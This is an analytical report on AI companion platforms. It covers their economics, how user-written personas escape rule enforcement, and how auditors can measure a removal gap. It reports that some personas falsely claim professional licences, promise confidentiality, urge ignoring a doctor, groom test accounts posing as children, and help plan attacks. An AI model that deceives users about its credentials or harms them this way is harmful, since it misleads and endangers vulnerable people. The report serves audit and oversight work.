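# Engagement incentives and underenforcement of safety rules on AI companion platforms

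## How AI companion platforms work, earn money and make rules

An AI companion platform is an online service whose main product is ongoing conversation with artificial characters. People use these services to talk to a friend, a romantic partner, a sympathetic listener or a character from a game, sometimes for months. Each character runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to reply to the user's messages. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions".

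Companion platforms generally publish rules for their characters, which typically forbid sexual content involving minors and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Some of the most used characters break such rules and stay available. Families have sued Character.AI, the best-known platform, over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A company's reasons for leaving such a character up are largely economic. A character that keeps people talking can bring in money, and searching hundreds of thousands of characters for violations costs money. Fines, lawsuits, nervous advertisers and app-store rules give companies reasons to enforce their rules.

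### Personas and conversations

A persona is an artificial character made up of a name, a description and a set of instructions to a language model. On many platforms, users write the personas. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, describe the usual process. The creator gives the persona a short public description and some tags, then writes a longer definition of its personality and background. Most personas also have an opening scenario, a paragraph that sets the scene before the chat begins. Once the creator publishes the persona, anyone on the platform can chat with it.

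Most platforms hide a character's full definition from other users, so an outside investigator can read the description and collect replies but usually cannot see what its author told the model to do.

The profile page also shows how many messages or chat sessions the persona has received from all users, a public measure of its popularity. Users find personas through search, tags, recommendations and the default listing on the home page. Platforms that order this listing by chat count direct new users to personas that are already popular. Character.AI does not publish a ranking, so Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, compiled one from interaction counts in April 2025 and discussions on Reddit. Half of their top ten came from existing anime and games, and the most popular anime persona had about 2.7 times as many interactions as the most popular original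 one.

Each time a user sends a message, the platform's software combines the persona's definition, the earlier conversation and the new message into one block of text. The model then generates a reply in character. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so in a very long chat the oldest messages drop out unless the software stores a summary. Two personas on one platform may run on the same model and differ only in the text that precedes the conversation.

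Many platforms take an existing model and train it further (fine-tuning) so that it stays in character and refuses less. Wei and colleagues warn that this can weaken the original model's safeguards, including in areas unrelated to role-play.

### Who writes the characters

Users create most of the characters on Character.AI, JanitorAI, SpicyChat, Chai and Talkie. The companies therefore have to police a huge and changing stock of user-made material, much as video-sharing sites do.

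Replika and Nomi instead give each user a private companion to adjust. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) lists human-like avatars and customisable personality traits among the common features of companion apps. Wei and colleagues left Replika out of their study because it centres on a single private avatar. Without a public catalogue, there are no chat counts to inspect and the company has no popular persona to protect. If the companion breaks the rules, the fault lies mostly in the company's own design.

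Large social networks have added AI personas to products that people already use for other things. About 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users talk to its AI companion, according to a figure that Qian and colleagues cite from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs chatbots in its Messenger app. *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’* (Iyer, 2025) describes a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that permitted the chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A company's internal standards can therefore be looser than outsiders would expect from its public statements.

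General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are not companion platforms in this sense, though some people use them as companions. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 12% of people who use generative AI had used it as a friend or someone to talk to, according to the House of Lords Library.

### Size of the sector

Wei and colleagues list monthly visits to 16 platforms with public catalogues, using figures from an index of AI websites. JanitorAI had 102.8 million visits and Character.AI had more than 100 million. Together they drew at least three-fifths of the total. SpicyChat had 34.4 million, PolyBuzz 19.1 million and Talkie 4.9 million, and the least visited, Botify AI, had about half a million. The figures count only website visits, so they probably understate the use of services that people reach mainly through a phone app.

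The most quoted figure for the United Kingdom is 46 to 91 million visits a month, from a scan of 110 services by Qian and colleagues. That total includes a loose estimate of companionship visits to general assistants, which assumes that between 3.4% and 39.8% of conversations with them amount to companionship. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) nonetheless gives the upper end as traffic to companion platforms. The scan's data imply a much smaller total for dedicated services, roughly 12 million visits a month, since romantic and sexual companion sites had 5.2 million UK visits a month and made up 44% of the market without the assistants. Worldwide, excluding the assistants leaves about 300 million visits, close to the sum of the visits that Wei and colleagues list.

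Revenue estimates disagree even more. The Bureau reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute put the UK sector's revenue at about £1.3 billion in 2024 and projected growth of 32% a year for the next four years, which would bring it to about £3.9 billion in 2028. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, or about $600 million a year. Web subscriptions would add to that, but hardly enough to close the gap, and the British estimate probably covers much more than companion apps.

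Time spent is just as hard to measure from outside. Character.AI's chief executive told a bankruptcy court that the platform had about 12 million monthly users who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Qian and colleagues found that users of comparable mixed-purpose services came back 16 times a month for about six minutes each time, or around an hour and a half a month. Their figure averages many products and misses most app use. The chief executive's figure is undated, so it may predate Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s. An estimate of a persona's engagement therefore depends on which kind of figure it is based on.

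### Income and the cost of a reply

Most platforms let people chat for free and charge for upgrades. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) report in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that Replika and Kindroid sell enhanced memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, while Character.AI's paid tier offers better memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without advertisements. Small operators do the same. Seewa AI, a one-man service that the Bureau examined, allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Its founder, Noé Campo, also built a system that sends inactive users emails that refer to their last conversation.

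Eom and colleagues argue that companion services earn mostly from subscriptions and paid features and do not depend on selling data to advertisers. Character.AI, however, introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025, and by August 2026 ads brought in nearly half its revenue.

Qian and colleagues also found in-app currencies, which give users something to buy besides a subscription, and schemes that pay creators of popular personas based on measures such as message count. These schemes give creators the same interest as the platform in keeping people talking. The researchers think this encourages creators to make personas more addictive or explicit.

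All these sources of income reward engagement, but engagement costs a companion platform more than it costs a social network. When someone scrolls for another hour on a social network, the company mostly serves copies of posts that other users wrote, at almost no extra cost, and shows more advertisements. A companion platform must generate each reply and pay for the computation this takes (the compute cost). Long chats tend to cost more per reply because the model has more text to process each time, though engineers can store and reuse part of that work.

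Suppose a reply costs the platform a tenth of a cent. A user who sends 200 messages a day then costs about $6 a month, which leaves $4 of a $10 subscription for everything else. At 400 messages a day, the user costs $12 a month and the platform loses money. The platform also loses money on every message from a free user who sees no advertisements. A persona with a very high chat count may therefore earn a lot or very little, depending on who chats with it.

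Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, with compute making up 45% of its costs. A buyer has won the auction for the platform and plans to keep it running, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The accounts of under-18s will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

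### The layers of enforcement

Negreiro and Anaç note that very few countries have laws written for AI companions, although general EU laws such as the Digital Services Act may apply. In practice, a persona often has to meet the platform's own terms of service and content guidelines, as well as ordinary criminal law. Platforms' rules differ, so a persona that breaks the rules on one may comply with them on another. SpicyChat, for example, labels some personas as adult and lets them produce sexual content. Qian and colleagues found that one of the 17 most popular companion platforms in the UK had neither a privacy policy nor terms of service.

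Automated filters handle most daily moderation. A platform can screen a persona's text when the author submits it, the user's messages as they arrive, and the model's replies before they appear on screen. The model may also refuse a request by itself. The effectiveness of these safeguards varies. Wei and colleagues put test questions about adult content to personas that were not supposed to produce any, and on average 46% of the answers were unsafe. The test used isolated questions and a general safety benchmark, not each platform's rules, so it measures filter failures better than breaches of particular rules.

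User reports catch some of what filters miss, but five of the platforms that Qian and colleagues reviewed had no clear reporting process. Someone also has to read the reports and the chats that the software flags. At AICHIKI, a Romanian role-play app, the founder, Rudolf Fancsiki, and his wife do this.

When a moderator decides that a persona breaks the rules, the platform can remove it or demote it. A demoted persona is hidden from search and recommendations but stays open to anyone who has the link. Demotion upsets users less because they keep their existing chats. Removal is more thorough, although the author or a fan can upload a copy under another name. Banning the author's account makes re-uploading harder, at least until the author opens a new one. A filter blocks a single reply and leaves the persona in place.

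Age checks limit who can use a platform but don't change its catalogue. Of the 16 popular UK platforms that had policies to examine, 15 had weak age verification, and the Bureau often found only a tickbox. Fancsiki told the Bureau that stronger checks would only drive users away.

### Underenforcement, neglect and tolerance

A violating persona is one that breaks the platform's published rules or the law, whether or not an observer finds it distasteful. The Bureau found characters on companion and role-play sites that included a "government-assigned girlfriend" and one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". The character looking for a suicide partner would break any rule against encouraging suicide. Whether the girlfriend breaks a rule depends on what the platform says about coercion. Wei and colleagues make a similar allowance for fiction, which needs villains.

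Underenforcement means that a platform leaves up personas that break its rules when it knows about them or could easily find them. Suppose a platform prohibits personas that promote extreme dieting. Over three months, forty users report one called Skinny Coach. The company reads the reports but leaves the persona in its search results. If the persona had a harmless description, few chats and no reports, leaving it up would be a failure of detection, not underenforcement.

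Neglect is underenforcement that happens because finding and removing a rule-breaking persona costs more than the platform expects to lose by leaving it up. Suppose the same platform bans personas that pose as licensed doctors but hosts 900 of them in a dozen languages, most with fewer than fifty chats. A keyword search would find most of them, but checking the results would take two moderators a month, and no regulator has asked about them. The company does nothing, even though it would lose little if they disappeared.

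Tolerance is underenforcement that happens because a persona's engagement is worth more to the platform than it expects to lose by leaving the persona up. Suppose a platform forbids personas that threaten users who try to end a chat. A jealous-boyfriend persona constantly breaks this rule, has 60 million chats and sits at the top of the home page. A moderator could delete it with one click, but a manager won't allow it because thousands of subscribers signed up to talk to it. Neglect can't explain that decision, because the company would lose only users by deleting the persona.

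## Measuring whether popular personas escape the rules

Most platforms publish their rules and show a chat count for each persona, so an outsider can check whether a platform removes popular personas less often than little-used ones when both break the same rule. This audit has five steps: choose a rule, sample personas, test them, report the violators and record what happens to them. The main published audits each cover only some of these steps.

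### How to run an audit

The auditor starts with a dated copy of the platform's terms and community guidelines, since companies rewrite them. Some rules are much easier to apply than others. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) notes that Character.AI forbids creators to make chatbots that give medical advice. Two people reading the same chat would usually agree on whether a persona had recommended a dose, but they might disagree about whether almost any horror story is "excessively violent", which Character.AI's terms also forbid. The auditor should write down what counts as a breach before looking at any personas. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a persona distasteful may stretch the rule to fit it.

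The auditor then needs two groups of personas that break the rule, one heavily used and one little used. A random sample of the catalogue may miss them, because some kinds of violation are very rare. *Character Flaws*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, searched five platforms for harmful personas live on 31 January 2025. It found no more than 50 hateful or violent extremist personas on any platform, though each hosted tens or hundreds of thousands of personas. If 50 personas out of 100,000 are extremist, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

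Auditors therefore have to search by keyword for each rule and sort the results by chat count. This gives only a minimum count of violating personas, because Graphika found creators using alternative spellings and coded language to evade moderators. In eating-disorder communities, for example, the singer Ed Sheeran's name often stands in for the disorder. Graphika also found about 11,000 personas that sexualised minors on Chub AI and just over 100 on the other four platforms combined, so a single violation rate for all five would mostly reflect Chub AI.

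A persona's public description is a poor guide to its behaviour. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls personas that advertised skills in "suicide prevention" but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. The auditor therefore has to chat with each persona, using the same script every time, and the script should be long enough for safeguards to weaken. Hengesbach and Winters talked to five therapist and psychiatrist personas about antidepressants. At first the personas discouraged the test user from stopping the drug abruptly, but later two of them wrote plans for tapering off it, and one urged the user to ignore the doctor's advice. A single question would probably have missed these later responses.

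An auditor also needs to know whether the breach comes from the persona's author or from the platform's model. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to state and federal regulators, created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The persona still claimed in the chat to have a North Carolina licence and gave a licence number. Deleting it would achieve little, because other therapist personas would probably do the same. To separate the two causes, an auditor can also run the script on a blank persona and count as violators only the personas that break the rule more often than the blank one. The people who judge the transcripts should not see the chat counts.

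Auditors should assess personas that sexualise children only from their labels and descriptions, as Graphika's analysts did, because chatting with them could produce illegal material. They should report such personas at once.

For other rules, the auditor reports the violators in both groups at the same time and in the same words, using the report button available to ordinary users, because a journalist's email to the press office is likely to get a quicker response. To learn whether the platform also looks for violators on its own, the auditor can leave a random part of each group unreported for the first month, but only where the breach is mild.

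The auditor then checks daily whether each persona appears in search, opens from a direct link and still replies. These checks distinguish removal from demotion. Creators delete some personas themselves, so it helps to track a group of rule-abiding personas too. If 3% of those vanish in a month, creators' deletions probably account for about 3 percentage points of the monthly removal rate among violators.

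Finally, the auditor searches again after 90 days for copies with the same names, pictures or creators. Copies are easy to upload. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, researchers published their own persona on Character.AI, and it went live immediately with no sign of a safety review.

### The comparison across 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues sampled and tested personas on 16 platforms, without reporting anything to the platforms. On each one, they took the 100 most popular personas and another 100 at random from the default listing. They divided 5,000 test questions into lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular persona, then reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random group. In all, 3,200 personas gave 160,000 answers.

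The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests with 16 categories, including illegal activities, defamation and manipulation. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some personas give a fixed first reply whatever the user types. A separate model, MD-Judge, rated the answers from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as unsafe. MD-Judge agreed with the researchers on 85% of the 500 answers they also judged by hand. If a persona was permitted to produce adult content, unsafe answers in that category did not count against it.

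The personas gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%. LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%, which was still higher than that of any general model. Outright refusals made up a smaller share of the personas' safe answers than of the general models', and Wei and colleagues suspect that the platforms have cut back on refusals to increase engagement.

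Popular personas gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, and the largest gaps in average score were about 10 percentage points. If popularity made no difference, the popular group would do worse on 13 or more platforms only about 1% of the time, so the association is probably real. But it is small compared with the 47-point difference between the companion platforms and the general models. Most of the unsafe answers therefore come from something that all of a platform's personas share, such as the model, its extra training or the role-play itself.

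The true popularity gap could be larger than the measured one. The random group came from the listing users see when they arrive, which often favours popular personas, so the sample probably contained few obscure ones. Errors by MD-Judge would also shrink the measured gap, by roughly 30% at the error rates the researchers found, if those rates are the same for both groups. On Character.AI and Dopple.ai, the researchers could not rank personas by use, so they relied on each platform's own "popular" list.

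But a persona can give an unsafe answer to a test question without breaking the platform's rules for characters. A pirate persona that explains a fraud when asked may break none of them, and its users may never ask. Some unsafe answers are also what readers of dark fiction want. Villains and criminals scored more than 15 points above their platform's average, and cruel personas about 13 points above it. Both differences are larger than the popularity gap. If users prefer darker characters, popular personas would score worse even on a platform that enforced its rules evenly.

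The study cannot rule this out, because it is correlational and did not track removals. Wei and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test, that strict safety measures might make popular personas less appealing and so give platforms less reason to adopt those measures.

The researchers also trained a program to pick out the least safe personas, mostly from public information such as tags and descriptions. It reached an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged personas that are unsafe with the share of unsafe personas that the program flags. The test left out personas with middling scores, so the program would do worse on a whole catalogue, but it could still help an auditor or moderator decide where to look first.

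### Audits by reporters and campaigners

Reporters and campaigners have mostly started from personas that seem to break a rule. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) describes a search for such personas on Character.AI, whose terms prohibit content "promoting terrorism or violent extremism". One user had published more than 20 personas, almost all of them based on young murderers. Five were versions of Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut in 2012, and the most used of these had over 27,000 chats. A persona of Eric Harris, one of the Columbine killers, had more than 157,400 chats, and Character.AI's home page recommended it to the reporters' underage test account.

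Futurism emailed Character.AI about three of the five Lanza personas and a few others. The company took down those three, left the other two up and did not suspend their author. This amounts to a small accidental experiment, since all five had the same author and subject but a journalist had named only three. Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) later reported that the company had removed the school-shooter chatbots.

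In March 2026, Futurism found personas of Lanza, Harris and many other killers through a keyword search. One account had 24 of them. Some showed thousands of interactions, fewer than the most used ones had in 2024. Character.AI may have deleted the popular versions and then let new ones accumulate, but the reporters did not follow individual personas over time, so their examples can't distinguish survivors from re-uploads. The two articles are good evidence of underenforcement, because Character.AI knew about this kind of persona and could have found more with a simple search. However, the reporters did not compare removal rates for popular and obscure personas, so the articles are only weak evidence that popularity protected personas from removal.

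Two audits of therapist personas, seven months apart, allow a rough comparison over time. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America searched Character.AI for "licensed therapist". The most used result had 46 million interactions, another had more than 800,000, and there were about sixty more results. On Meta's AI Studio, a similar service for making characters, the most used therapist had 2 million interactions. When testers asked the persona with 46 million interactions for its licence number, it claimed two professional credentials and replied that its code of ethics prevented it from giving the number.

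On 14 January 2026, the four most used general therapists and the top psychiatrist that Hengesbach and Winters found on Character.AI had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions each. The persona with 46 million was not among them. Character.AI may have removed it or hidden it from search, or its author may have withdrawn it. Hengesbach and Winters may also have left it out because they wanted general therapists and it advertised one kind of therapy. If the company removed it after the complaint, its popularity did not protect it once regulators had heard of it.

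The personas that remained had 18.6 million interactions in total. One described itself as a licensed therapist and another as a psychiatrist who could diagnose and treat patients. All five told the test user the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms let the company use what people type. The sample is tiny, with one patient scenario for all five personas, and includes no little-used therapist personas.

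The parents' campaign group ParentsTogether Action ran a longer test of Character.AI in 2025 with another group, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 personas. They logged 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes, and classified 296 of them as grooming and sexual exploitation. Some of the replies would break almost any platform's rules. In one, a 34-year-old teacher persona confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old pupil.

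The total is hard to interpret. It counts replies, so a single bad conversation can add many. The definition of harm includes excessive praise and failure to challenge a stereotype, and the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They chose personas that had at least 5,000 previous interactions and would appeal to the invented children. After 15 minutes with each, they dropped the 24 that contributed little to the conversation and talked at length to the other 26. Most of the evidence therefore came from the most engaging personas, and the researchers had no comparison group of little-used ones.

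CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, tested whole products. Posing as 13-year-old boys, they questioned ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports 18 scenarios and 720 responses, from one account in the United States and one in Ireland. The scenarios covered school shootings, assassinations and bombings. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts included hints of the user's motives, such as racist cues, and that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

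Character.AI helped with targets and weapons 83.3% of the time, according to the CNN figure that Futurism quoted. If the researchers split the responses evenly, that is 60 of 72, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect on 25 November, so its results may mix replies from before and after the change. The percentage covers Character.AI as a whole, so it can't show whether the platform treats popular personas differently.

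### The removal gap

The missing measurement is the removal gap. This is the share of little-used rule-breaking personas that a platform removes within a set time, minus the share of popular rule-breaking personas removed in the same time. A positive gap means that the popular ones stay up more often.

Suppose an auditor reports 200 popular violators and 200 matched little-used ones. After 30 days the platform has removed 120 of the popular group (60%) and 160 of the little-used group (80%). The removal gap is 20 percentage points. A different 400 personas would have given a slightly different answer, so the auditor also needs a margin of error. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is:

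√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045

The standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 11 to 29 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 20 personas in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −8 to 48 points, and the auditor could not tell whether there was a gap.

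The formula assumes that the platform decides on each persona separately. If one author wrote 24 of them and the platform bans that author, all 24 disappear together, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. The simplest fix is to include only one persona per author.

A larger sample won't repair a bad match between the groups. Suppose the platform pays no attention to popularity. It removes 90% of severe violators, such as personas that encourage suicide, and 50% of mild ones, such as personas with false credentials. The auditor's popular group happens to contain mostly mild violators, and the little-used group mostly severe ones:

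| Group | Severe violators | Mild violators | Removed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 50 | 150 | 45 + 75 = 120 (60%) |
| Little used | 150 | 50 | 135 + 25 = 160 (80%) |

The auditor finds the same 20-point gap and the same interval as before, even though the platform treated popular and little-used personas alike. Comparing severe violations with severe ones and mild violations with mild ones would reveal the mistake, because the gap would be zero in both comparisons.

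Bad matching can also hide a real gap. Suppose the platform removes 70% of severe violators and 30% of mild ones when they are popular, but 90% and 50% when they are little used. If three-quarters of the popular group are severe violators and only a quarter of the little-used group are, the platform removes 60% of each group. The auditor would report no gap, even though the platform favours popular personas by 20 points at every level of severity.

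Severity is the most important thing to match, but language and the persona's age matter too. Moderators may be slower in languages that few of them read. A persona with millions of chats has usually been online for a long time, and moderators may have already reviewed it and decided that it complies. Matching personas by age partly controls for this. The auditor should also check whether the platform interprets the rule differently than the auditor does before calling its decision lenient.

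Reports from other users can skew the comparison in the opposite direction. A persona with a million users attracts more complaints than one with fifty, so a platform that works through its reports would tend to remove popular violators sooner. The platform may therefore be somewhat lenient toward popular personas even when the measured gap is zero. The auditor cannot see the other reports, but a regulator or litigator can ask the company for them and compare personas with similar numbers of complaints.

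The time limit also affects the result. A company might send popular personas to a senior reviewer who takes 40 days and removes as many in the end. The gap in removals would be large at 30 days and zero at 90, so the auditor should publish both figures. During the extra weeks, the popular personas would be talking to far more people than the little-used ones.

Re-uploaded copies can widen the gap further after the platform has acted. In the worked example, suppose fans re-upload 60 of the 120 removed popular personas within 90 days, while 16 of the 160 removed little-used ones return. The share that stays down falls to 30% for the popular group and 72% for the little-used group, a gap of 42 points. Part of that gap comes from the fans' persistence, so the auditor should report it separately from the 20-point gap in the platform's original decisions.

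## Calculating what a violating persona is worth to its platform

A removal gap can show that a platform spares popular rule-breakers, but not whether money is the reason. To test that, an investigator has to compare the revenue a persona brings in with what the platform risks by leaving it up. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to make such comparisons in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

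### Deriving the keep-up condition

Becker treated breaking the law as a choice made under uncertainty. An offender gains an amount Y from the offence. With probability p, the authorities catch the offender and impose a fine f. The offender's expected utility is then:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U is the satisfaction a person gets from a given amount of money. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the formula reduces to Y − p × f, so the offence is profitable on average whenever Y is larger than p × f.

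A platform that hosts a violating persona faces a similar choice. Let M be the persona's monthly engagement and v the net value of one unit of it, meaning revenue and any other benefit minus compute cost. Let q be the chance that leaving the persona up for a month brings a penalty, and F the size of that penalty, including damages, fines and the loss of advertisers or distribution. If the platform leaves the persona up, it can expect each month:

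M × v − q × F

If the platform removes the persona, some of its users will move to another persona on the same service. Let s be the share of the engagement that leaves the platform altogether, and c the cost of finding, reviewing and removing the persona. The platform can then expect:

(1 − s) × M × v − c

A profit-seeking platform leaves the persona up when doing so gives the larger amount. Subtracting (1 − s) × M × v from both amounts and rearranging gives the keep-up condition:

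s × M × v + c > q × F

The platform pays c once, while the other amounts recur every month, so c must be divided by the number of months the persona would otherwise stay up. A $6 review of a persona that would last two years costs $0.25 a month.

Only engagement that would leave the platform if a persona were removed counts toward that persona's value. A persona with 100,000 units of monthly engagement, 30% of which would leave, accounts for 30,000 units, which is more than the 20,000 from a persona with a million units, 2% of which would leave.

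When almost nobody uses a persona, s × M × v is close to zero and the condition for leaving it up becomes c > q × F, which is neglect. When s × M × v alone is larger than q × F, the platform would keep the persona even if finding and removing it cost nothing, which is tolerance. Some cases are mixed. If the engagement is worth $3 a month, removal costs $3 a month and the expected penalty is $5, the platform leaves the persona up, but cheaper moderation or lower engagement could change that.

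The condition shares some of Becker's simplifications. Only the product of q and F matters, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million has the same effect as a 1-in-100 chance of losing $500,000. In practice, a company that fears closure may worry more about the larger loss, while one with few assets may ignore the part it could never pay. Managers also rarely do this calculation for a single persona. They decide how many moderators to hire and which personas need a senior reviewer's approval before removal, and those decisions produce the pattern that an audit finds.

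### How popularity changes the result

Popularity raises both sides of the inequality. A persona with more users brings in more revenue, but it can also harm more people and attract more complaints and reporters. Suppose the expected penalty is an amount a that applies even to an unused persona, plus an amount b for each unit of monthly engagement:

q × F = a + b × M

The platform then leaves the persona up when:

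(s × v − b) × M + (c − a) > 0

Whether a platform gains more by keeping a violating persona than by removing it depends on whether each extra unit of engagement adds more value than it adds in expected penalty, and on whether removing the persona costs more than the penalty for keeping one that nobody uses.

| | Engagement adds more value than penalty (s × v > b) | Engagement adds more penalty than value (s × v < b) |
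|---|---|---|
| Removal costs more than the basic penalty (c > a) | Leaves all violators up | Leaves little-used violators up, removes popular ones |
| Removal costs less than the basic penalty (c < a) | Removes little-used violators, leaves popular ones up | Removes all violators |

A positive removal gap appears only when removal is cheap and a persona's value grows faster with reach than the expected penalty does. The platform then keeps violating personas whose monthly engagement exceeds M = (a − c) / (s × v − b). If a is $2, c is $0.50, s × v is $0.05 and b is $0.02, the cutoff is 50 units.

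A platform that removes no violating personas has no removal gap, even though it may be neglecting the obscure ones and tolerating the popular ones. An auditor who finds no gap should also check how many violating personas the platform removes in total.

The straight line is also a simplification. Damages to injured users rise with the number of users, but a fine for each violating persona doesn't, except that popular personas are easier to notice. One national news story can also make the expected penalty jump, so a platform might keep moderately popular violators and remove the most famous ones.

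### What a user is worth in cash

Few companion companies publish accounts, but Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe its finances to the bankruptcy court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took the figures from the news site 404 Media. Between January and August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

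The platform is usually said to have 20 million monthly users. The Kentucky Attorney General used that figure in a complaint against the company, and PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* dates it to February 2025. Dividing peak revenue and the 2025 compute bill by 20 million gives about $0.27 of revenue and $0.50 of compute costs per user per month.

That estimate is rough because the revenue comes from August 2026, when the platform probably had far fewer users. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) places the subscription and total revenue peaks in different periods, but Rijo's breakdown puts both in that month, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Other figures allow a closer match between dates. PYMNTS put revenue in mid-2025 at about $30 million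 a year, or $2.5 million a month. For 2026, the best available audience figure is Adams's undated 12 million monthly users.

| Figures used | Monthly users | Revenue per user | Compute per user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue, 2025 compute and users | 20 million | 26.5¢ | 50¢ | −23.5¢ |
| 2025 figures throughout | 20 million | 12.5¢ | 50¢ | −37.5¢ |
| 2026 figures throughout | 12 million | 44¢ | 58¢ | −14¢ |

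The average user cost more than they brought in on every version. If v were negative for a persona's users, the platform would save money by removing the persona, and tolerance could not explain why the persona stayed up.

But an average may not be accurate for the users of one persona. The compute bill probably includes training and testing as well as replies to users, especially in the years when Character.AI still built its own models. A company may also reserve computing capacity in advance. Losing a few thousand users then saves no money until the contract ends, and v is close to the full 44¢ of revenue until then.

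Revenue is also very uneven across users. According to Rijo, Character.AI had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, or 0.7% of its 20 million users. Each paid $9.99 a month, so a persona whose users often subscribe could be worth many times the average. In 2026 the company limited free users' messages, which makes sense if it was losing money on them.

The research firm Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Chai earns about $40 million a year from over 10 million users, or at most 33¢ a month each, and keeps compute costs down by using smaller models. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* estimates that Replika has roughly 2 million users and at least $24 million in revenue, or about $1 a month each. Neither estimate includes compute costs per user, but both companies could plausibly make money on an average user.

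An outside investigator can usually see how many messages a persona gets but not how many users it has. Sacra reports that Character.AI handles over a billion queries a day. If each query is one message, its 12 million users send about 2,500 messages each per month. At that rate, a thousand messages bring in about 18¢ and cost about 23¢ to answer.

At these rates, an individual persona brings in little revenue. The therapist persona with 46 million interactions would have brought in about $8,000 over its lifetime, even at 2026 revenue rates, and a school-shooter persona with 5,000 interactions less than a dollar. Neglect therefore explains the little-used killer personas that Futurism found in 2026 better than tolerance does, unless those personas attracted people who went on to use the rest of the platform.

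### Why a loss-making platform may still prize engagement

A company can lose cash on each user and still have good reason to keep them. Character.AI raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In 2025 it explored a sale or new funding, and PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times its recent revenue. With 20 million monthly users, that valuation comes to $50 per user. Losing a user would have saved the company 37.5¢ a month but could have cost its owners $50 in a sale, or about $2.08 a month spread over two years.

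Investors had reason to expect growth. Companion apps earned more than 12 times as much on mobile in the first quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. A company in such a crowded market may accept losses on its users in the hope of earning more from them later. Character.AI had some success with this, as its advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026.

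The bankruptcy auction gives a less optimistic valuation. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, is paying $24.7 million in cash for the platform, its models and 21 million accounts, or $1.18 per account, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company values the bid at over $32 million, including non-cash consideration, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

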